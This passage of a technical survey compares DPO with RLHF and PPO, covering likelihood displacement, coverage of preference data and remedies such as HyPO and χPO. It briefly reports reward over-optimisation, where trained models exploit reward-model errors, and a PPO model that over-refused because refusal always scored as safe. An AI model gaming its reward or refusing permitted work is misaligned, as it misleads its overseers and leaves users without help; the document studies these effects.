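The gain on reasoning may arise because the added terms use information that the Bradley–Terry loss discards. A correct solution is correct whatever the alternative was, so the label on each response is meaningful on its own. In ordinary chat, a label only compares the two answers, which may be why the same terms did harm in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The gain on reasoning can't come from restoring lost probability, because a separate reward model doesn't assign probabilities to text.

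### Likelihood displacement

According to *MaPPO* (2025), Pal and colleagues showed mathematically and in experiments that a DPO step often makes both responses in a pair less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues write in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that Pal and colleagues attributed this to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes of wording turn one response into the other.

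Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. It is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

One possible cause is that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before starting DPO. *From r to Q* (2024) argues that the probability of those responses should then be expected to fall during DPO. The log-ratio, averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive. If the preferred responses resemble the reference model's own output, their average log-ratio should fall as soon as training changes the model. In the paper's experiments, implicit rewards fell when DPO followed this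 fine-tuning and were positive when it did not.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement needs neither this first stage nor a large dataset nor long responses. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. Each row of this table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of the preferred word | Words that became more likely |
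|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, and forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "No", "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

These models had gone through the initial fine-tuning, but results were similar for models without it and for training with IPO. When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability moved to variants of the preferred word that differ only in a capital letter or a space. When they had similar meanings, much of the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning.

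Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that represent words in the network. The network multiplies each word's vector by a hidden state to get the word's score, and a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have two components, the first of which runs from negative to positive meaning, with "Yes" at (1, 0.5), "No" at (−1, 0.5) and "Never" at (−1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0.5, 0), which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden state by this amount changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. If "No" starts at 60 per cent and the other two at 20 per cent each, "No" falls to 46 per cent and "Never" to 12, while "Yes" rises to 42. The step still raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from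 3 to 3.85.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over all the words of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This score is the gradient condition given earlier with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the score needed testing.

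They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest to the highest, and trained a model on each group separately. The preferred responses' log-probability rose in the groups with the lowest scores, and in the other groups it fell more as the score increased. They found the same ordering on a second dataset. Edit distance was a much worse predictor. The preferred responses became more likely at almost every level of edit distance, which suggests that small wording differences weren't the main cause in these datasets.

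*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, with hardly any effect on unrelated responses. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. The paper suggests that such spillover between related pairs can cause displacement in a large dataset. Spillover may make displacement worse, but in the one-word experiments displacement occurred without any other pairs.

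### Training on refusals made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues' most serious example of catastrophic displacement comes from safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

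The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent after training, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The researchers had not asked the models to be helpful or to balance safety against anything else, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

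In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and the overall probability of refusing also fell, much as "No" lost probability to "Yes" in the one-word experiment. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so the filter has to discard most of the data. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the preferred response's likelihood also prevented the fall, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

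Overfitting explains only part of this result. Choosing at random between two responses of the same kind, instead of using the reward model, led to similar results. Most labels in that version were random, so the true margin on those pairs was zero and any margin DPO learned was a fit to chance. But a separate reward model could fit the same random labels by moving its scores for two refusals slightly apart, without making refusals as a group less likely. The noise left DPO no useful margin to learn, but trying to learn one did so much damage because of the way DPO produces a margin.

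The result also weakens Yuan and colleagues' view that ignoring absolute reward is harmless outside reasoning. A request for dangerous instructions has many acceptable refusals, but the probability didn't stay on those refusals. Yuan and colleagues may still be right about ordinary chat. Razin and colleagues note that developers have often used DPO successfully to improve instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

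### The effect of longer training

Displacement tends to worsen as training continues. One reason is the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as probability increasingly concentrating on the outputs that were already most likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it is late in DPO training.

The effect follows from the softmax, the formula that turns the scores of possible next words into probabilities. Suppose that at one position in a rejected response, three words have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the third is the word that actually appears. A gradient step of size 1 that makes the third word less likely lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.70 and 0.29. The new probabilities are 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. The second word has lost about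 a quarter of its probability, even though the step was meant to make only the third word less likely. Once the preferred and rejected responses have diverged, training on the preferred response does not directly offset this loss, because it raises the probabilities of words that follow different text.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on chat comparisons. DPO lowered the average log-probability of held-out preferred responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. A drop of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, but for a 100-token response this amounts to making each token only about 11 per cent less likely.

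They compared several remedies on the same model:

| Method | Change in preferred response's log-probability | Change in margin between log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | 7.77 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | 8.48 |

Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number between 0 and 1. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Mouiche and Bahi's method shrinks the rejected response's influence once that response has become unlikely. The three methods with the smallest margins did best at keeping the preferred response likely. Yang and colleagues had also found this trade-off between a large margin and a likely preferred response. In their experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, DPO-Shift largely prevented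 the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. It failed on a much smaller model, which suggests that the multiplier's setting doesn't transfer easily between models.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, followed individual responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for four passes over a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept falling in each of the next three. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the model before training:

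| Passes over the data | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Pipano and colleagues based their new loss on their explanation of displacement. If t is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the KL penalty is the sum of t log t over all responses, weighted by the reference probabilities. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37. It can't reach that value for every response, because the probabilities must sum to one. But they proved that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that narrower penalty, the best solution makes every response in the dataset at most 0.37 times as likely as it was under the reference model, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.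 They therefore replaced t log t with (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1.

The theorem describes one set of ideal solutions to the DPO loss and doesn't show that training finds them. The experiment supports the new loss more directly, since only 4.21 per cent of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass continued to do so. But the preferred summaries still became less likely on average, though more slowly, and neither method ever improved much on the original model. In this setting, the new loss mainly prevented the harm from training too long.

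The same pattern appears in a model that answers questions about images. *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. It ended up lower, as did the reward of the rejected responses.

### Whether a higher likelihood is better

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the preferred response likely improves the model, as it should if displacement were harmful in itself. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. They then compared the average log-probability of the preferred responses with how often a leading reward model favoured the trained model's answers over those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

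Shi and colleagues found the best results when models gave the preferred responses a middling likelihood. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the data with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood recalled facts better, while a slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output and better answers to new prompts. Wider likelihood gaps between preferred and rejected responses didn't reliably improve results, and very wide gaps went with worse answers. The study used a reward model as the judge, so the exact position of the peak may partly reflect that model's biases.

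This result fits what Pipano and colleagues found after their first pass. DPO and the new loss scored nearly the same on general chat benchmarks (29.6 and 29.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length), even though DPO had displaced the preferred responses more. The result fits less well with Yuan and colleagues' belief that higher rewards for preferred responses mean better performance, but they were writing about reasoning, where fewer other answers are correct.

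One remedy, Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this penalty becomes large only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero, and that the loss still favours driving the rejected response's probability to zero. Other developers, including those of Llama 3.1, add a term that rewards a higher likelihood for the preferred response, which can raise it above the level at which Shi and colleagues found the best answers.

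Some newer methods try to learn from the similar pairs that Razin and colleagues' filter would discard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces a curriculum method, which controls the order in which a model is trained on easy and difficult pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback did better with this method than with DPO-Positive or an added likelihood term. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle similar pairs without the DPO loss. They make small random changes to the model, check whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update. They report gains over existing methods on several model families. Both results suggest that similar pairs contain useful information that DPO uses badly.

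### Training pairs that stay in the wrong order

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that DPO in one sense barely fits its training pairs, although the findings so far could suggest that it fits them too well. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the language model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On most of the common preference datasets tested, models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60 per cent. Four widely used 7-billion-parameter chat models scored 53 or 54 per cent on one dataset after a correction for length, and between 40 and 42 per cent without it. Scores below 50 per cent are possible partly because the preferred response is usually longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities.

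Chen and colleagues trained three language models with DPO for five passes over Anthropic's chat comparisons. The loss on the training pairs fell steadily and the margins grew. But by the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun.

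The reason is that the DPO loss measures each probability relative to the reference model. If the rejected response starts out e^c times as likely as the preferred one, the order is right only once the loss on that pair is at or below

−log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and c = 2, a loss of 0.598 is enough. With c = 20, an ordinary gap between two long texts, the loss must fall to 0.127. If training closes half of that gap, the implicit margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The implicit reward then orders the pair correctly and predicts that people choose the preferred response 73 per cent of the time, yet the language model still assigns the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one. The accuracy figures for implicit rewards earlier in this report are therefore much higher than ranking accuracy, without contradicting it.

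Low ranking accuracy is weak evidence against overfitting, because a model can fit chance features in its implicit rewards while its raw probabilities still rank the answers as the reference model does. Low accuracy isn't clearly a fault either, since RLHF and DPO are meant to keep the language model near the reference model, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

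Chen and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model would rank far more pairs correctly, typically more than 90 per cent for the same four chat models without the length correction. This figure depends on how strong people's preferences are. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response and β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies that response's odds over the other by about a million. That corrects many pairs, but with c = 20 the rejected response would still be about 460 times as likely as the preferred one. When all the annotators of a pair agreed, Chen and colleagues assumed a near-certain preference, which makes almost any wrong order correctable in theory. A handful of unanimous labels doesn't justify such certainty, so the gap between actual and ideal accuracy is probably smaller than they estimate.

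In their last experiment, they followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through one pass of DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 training prompts. At first, ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out comparisons was still falling then, so the model was getting better at predicting new preferences while writing worse answers. The usual guard against overfitting, stopping when the held-out loss stops improving, would have ended training too late.

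## Experiments on responses that the preference data does not cover

Held-out comparisons can fail to reveal a decline in quality because they contain the same kinds of response as the training data, while the trained language model may write quite different ones. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. As DPO moved the model away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell.

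Coverage describes how well the compared responses represent those that a language model might write after training. A comparison constrains the rewards of the two responses in it and, through shared features, the rewards of similar ones. An optimiser can move probability to any response, including those whose reward is badly wrong. When the compared responses come from the reference model, the usual measure of coverage is the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). If this ratio is 1,000, the trained model writes the response 1,000 times as often as it appeared in the data, so an error in its reward matters 1,000 times as much as it did during fitting.

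### Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues compared the language models that PPO and DPO can produce under ideal training. For PPO, they took each reward function that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss and the language model that maximises that reward minus the KL penalty. They proved that every such language model also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss also has minimisers that PPO cannot produce.

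If a reward model r has the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss, the best language model for r has the lowest possible DPO loss. By the formula behind DPO, this language model's implicit reward margins equal those of r, so its DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of r. No language model can have a lower DPO loss, because every implicit reward is itself a reward function. Avoiding a separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the danger of exploiting a faulty one. If PPO can reach a bad solution through an error in r, that solution also minimises the DPO loss.

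A counterexample shows that the reverse is false. It has one prompt, three possible responses and a single comparison, in which A beat B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero when b is zero, whatever the value of a, so the model can give C a probability of 0.9 without increasing the loss. PPO can't produce this model, because the reference model gives C a probability of zero and the best language model's probability for C is a multiple of that.

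The example depends on that exact zero, which a softmax never produces. If C has any positive reference probability, some reward function fits the comparison equally well and gives C a high enough reward for PPO to favour it. With β = 0.1 and a reference probability of one in a million, C needs a reward only 1.6 above the alternatives to reach a probability of 0.9. The theorem therefore gives PPO little protection in practice, and PPO's result depends heavily on how the reward model scores responses that nobody compared.

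Xu and colleagues acknowledge that learned reward models can also overrate responses that the preference data does not cover, and they say the root cause is the data's narrow coverage. They tested DPO and PPO on an artificial problem with eight prompts, eight responses and only a few comparisons per prompt. DPO and the reward model both overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the correct answers.

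### Why a penalty on fresh samples helps

During PPO training, the language model generates new responses, and the KL penalty applies to each one. If the model begins to generate C often, the penalty on C grows. In the one-in-a-million case, by the time C's probability reaches 0.9, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log(900,000), or 1.37, from the reward of each sample of C. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so its loss contains no such term for C.

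Song, Swamy and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that this difference matters even when DPO's implicit rewards are almost exactly right on the covered responses. Suppose A and B are equally good, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.1. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01, the probabilities of A and B fall to 0.452 each, and the remaining 0.095 goes to C. The reference model never writes C, so the KL divergence is infinite. They also proved that IPO has the same weakness.

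RLHF avoids this outcome if the learned rewards stay between −R and R. After ideal training, the model's average reward minus its penalty is at least as high as the reference model's. The two average rewards can differ by at most 2R, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. Let ε be the average squared error of the rewards on the data. Leaving out constants, the shortfall from the best possible result is then at most

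DPO: C_global · √ε

RLHF: C_local · √ε

where C_global is the largest coverage ratio that any language model could have, and C_local is the largest ratio among models within RLHF's KL limit.

For text, C_global is at least the number of possible responses, because a language model could put all its probability on the reference model's least likely response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. C_local is smaller but can still be very large. With a KL divergence of 10, a response that the trained model writes half the time could have been hundreds of millions of times less likely under the reference model. The theory explains why fresh samples help, but it does not rule out the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured under PPO.

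Song and colleagues then added a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO and called the method hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). On Reddit summaries, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4 to 30.7 per cent. Nobody labelled the fresh samples, so they added no information about people's preferences, and the gains must have come from better use of the information DPO already had.

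Moving probability to an unseen response can also be correct. In another example by Song and colleagues, a linear model describes A, B and C by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and all three start with equal probability. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and people prefer B. Relative to A's score, training that raises B's by 1 raises C's by 2, which changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared responses become less likely, as in likelihood displacement, but this is the right outcome if the true reward is also linear in these features and C is best. Otherwise, the same training makes a bad response more likely. Which case applies can't be determined from the data.

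### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues tested the two methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety. Their training data favoured the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on a general set of instructions called Alpaca. The helpfulness scores in this table are relative to a published model:

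| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
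| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning brings the reference model closer to the responses in the preference data. It raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points and hardly changed PPO's, which fits the coverage explanation. The success of iterative DPO also fits. In this method, the current model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the result. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues from theory that repeating these rounds helps because, with large enough batches, each update brings the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and leads to a smaller error.

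Filtering raised DPO's safety rate even though it left fewer responses covered, so coverage can't explain the effect. In a pair of two unsafe responses, the label still favours one of them, so these pairs may teach the model to favour unsafe responses. PPO also depended on the mix of pairs. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses lowered its safety rate to 92.6 per cent. Removing pairs of two safe responses as well made it refuse often and lowered its helpfulness to −8.04. Xu and colleagues suggest that it refused because the reward model had learned only about safety, and refusing is always safe.

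They tested narrow data more directly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's chat comparisons, by training on one subset about helpfulness. A reward model that played no part in training scored the results:

| Method | Trained on the subset | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.544 | 0.615 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 0.718 |

The model scored 0.532 before preference training. With the narrower data, PPO kept 38 per cent of its improvement over that score and DPO kept 14 per cent.

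GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 HH-RLHF prompts. It preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO's answer 45 times and DPO's 29 times.

Later work did not find a general advantage for PPO in dialogue. He et al. compared ten existing methods on HH-RLHF, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. DPO and IPO, which use only the fixed dataset, beat the starting model 84.3 and 84.5 per cent of the time. PPO and RLOO, which train on fresh samples, beat it 80.9 and 84.6 per cent of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 72.8 per cent for PPO, 72.4 per cent for IPO and 68.7 per cent for DPO. The models, tuning and judge all differ from those of Xu et al., and any of these differences could explain the change in results.

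### Competitive programming

The largest gaps that Xu and colleagues found were in programming. They trained Code Llama models on APPS, a collection of problems with test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were correct. This table gives the share of introductory problems that each model solved in five attempts:

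| Model | Before preference training | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten that passed the public tests. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 per cent of the test problems before preference training and 22.4 per cent after PPO. It solved 3.2 per cent after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets.

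These results provide little evidence about Bradley–Terry reward models, because PPO's reward came directly from the tests. Poor coverage can't fully explain DPO's failure, because iterative DPO learned largely from the starting model's own programs, with almost perfect labels, and still made every model worse. The likelihood displacement that Yuan and colleagues saw in reasoning models is another possible cause, though Xu and colleagues didn't measure it here.

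The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from changing the reference model. A 13-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning on the task solved an average of 0.24 per cent of APPS problems after DPO training. Starting from a fine-tuned model, whose programs were closer to the preference data, raised this to 12.8 per cent. The same change raised PPO's average only from 13.8 to 15.1 per cent.

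PPO also needed careful tuning to perform well. With small batches and a standard set-up, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent, well below iterative DPO. Rescaling the reward signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4. For DPO, changing β between 0.05 and 0.2 made almost no difference on APPS.

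### Separate and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues tested how accurately each kind of reward ranks responses. They trained on one of three datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They then tested each reward on the two datasets it hadn't seen and on three others, which contain chat answers, answers based on web searches, and summaries. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the five unfamiliar datasets, with the implicit reward first:

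| Model | Trained on Arena | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 59.2 / 62.2 | 59.7 / 64.1 | 62.0 / 65.6 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 64.3 / 65.3 | 66.3 / 68.3 | 67.7 / 69.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62.6 / 64.6 | 63.2 / 68.1 | 66.4 / 69.2 |

The separate reward model scored higher than the implicit reward in all nine cases, but the gap between them was much smaller than the drop both showed on unfamiliar data. Both averaged about 77 per cent on held-out data from the training source. On the unfamiliar datasets, the separate models averaged 66 per cent and the implicit rewards 64. Part of this drop may come from noisier labels in some test sets, which would lower the score of even a perfect reward model.

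Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and responses one at a time with the smaller Gemma model. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used responses generated by Llama 3 models. The separate reward model was more accurate in both tests, although in Hong and colleagues' experiment separate models also lost accuracy when responses came from new sources.

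In some tests, the implicit reward did better than the separate model. The smaller Gemma model's implicit reward was about one percentage point ahead when it was trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or on Nectar, another chat dataset. On RewardBench, the Arena-trained implicit reward averaged 60.1 per cent against the separate model's 56.3, mostly because it scored nearly 12 points higher in reasoning. After training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the separate model scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

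The difference in accuracy affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on the smaller Gemma model with each kind of reward as the judge. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1 per cent after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with the separate reward model and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit rewards generalise worse because the same network must also learn to write good responses, which is often harder than judging them. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The language model behind the implicit reward couldn't produce a single correct route, yet the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new graphs 99.3 per cent of the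 time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the separate reward model. This counts against that explanation and in favour of Razin and colleagues' own, that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words.

### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from classical overfitting. Held-out data can reveal overfitting, but over-optimisation raises a causal question about how people would judge a response that is not in the data. Collecting more comparisons of the usual kind may never answer that question.

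They ask whether the missing information makes over-optimisation unavoidable or whether existing algorithms are at fault, and they largely blame the algorithms. A cautious algorithm can treat the rewards of poorly covered responses as uncertain and avoid relying on them. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to enforce this because it grows only with the logarithm of the coverage ratio, so they add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. In the earlier example, where C's probability rises from one in a million to 0.9, with β = 0.1 the average KL penalty is about 1.2 and the chi-squared penalty is about 81,000.

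The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), makes a small change to DPO. Wherever the DPO loss has log(π/π₀), the new loss has

π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)

and it limits the resulting margin to a fixed range. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the method does nearly as well as any language model that the data cover well, given enough comparisons. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, however well the developer chooses β, while χPO's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons halves the first and cuts the second to a tenth.

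The guarantee assumes that every language model the method could select has limited implicit margins, even for responses outside the data. This assumption alone excludes the DPO solution in Xu and colleagues' counterexample. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because the best model under their penalty satisfies it, but the loss limits margins only for the pairs in the dataset.

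They tested the method on Reddit summaries:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO performed equally well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a weak penalty and long training, both of which ruin DPO. The experiment can't separate over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, because extra passes over the same comparisons encourage both.

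### When RLHF beats DPO

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the methods with unlimited comparisons of the reference model's responses and perfect training. (A different team led by another Shi studied likelihood over-optimisation.) The outcome depends on what the two networks can express:

| | Language model can express the best solution | Language model cannot |
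|---|---|---|
| Reward model can express the true reward | Equal | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is never worse and sometimes better | Either can be better |

If neither the reward model nor the language model is flexible enough but both can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO again do equally well, and DPO on newly generated and labelled responses can beat both. When only the language model is too limited, new responses don't always close the gap between DPO and RLHF. These differences can arise even with unlimited comparisons.

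Shi and colleagues found another advantage of RLHF over DPO when data is limited. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A separate reward model can learn those k features directly, but DPO's implicit reward for the first token must also account for how the reference model is likely to continue, which can involve all d features. Ignoring constants, a useful estimate takes about k log d comparisons for the reward model and d for DPO, which is about 35 and 1,000 if d is 1,000 and k is 5. The reward model needs this few only with a fitting method designed to find a few important features, which ordinary reward training doesn't use.

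Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) supported the same conclusion. As Shi and colleagues reduced the training data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000, separate reward models outperformed implicit ones. They argue that real reward models usually resemble the case where RLHF performs better, but experiments on such a small language model can't establish this for current models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute the gap between the two methods to the reference model instead. They argue that the methods are equivalent only if the ideal RLHF model makes each preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. But they concede that RLHF then also leaves the rejected response more likely. With enough labels on the pair, DPO's best fit gives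 the same odds, so both methods share this limitation.

Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that DPO and RLHF each have a weakness. While the model was close to the reference model, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same KL divergence, possibly because it learns directly from human labels. At larger divergences, DPO's win rate fell while RLHF's kept rising over the range tested. But when the researchers weakened the KL penalty on methods that use a separate reward model, the trained models' implicit rewards eventually agreed with held-out human choices less than half the time. This suggests that part of the gain in reward came from exploiting the reward model's errors.

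Their own method, Ultra-DPO, adds fresh samples to DPO and scores them with DPO's implicit reward. It won 87.8 per cent of comparisons on HH-RLHF, more than any of the ten other methods. The added term can push the model back towards the reference model, as HyPO does, or further away from it. Pushing it further away worked better, up to a point, whereas Song and colleagues had improved DPO by pulling the model back. The best direction may depend on how far DPO has already moved the model from the reference model.

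### How much the Bradley–Terry assumption matters

The theoretical results of Song et al., Huang et al. and Shi et al. all assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and DPO can fail even when that assumption holds. IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry loss but has the same problem with uncovered responses. HyPO and iterative DPO both keep the Bradley–Terry loss and improved on DPO, which suggests that narrow data and offline training are more important causes than the loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

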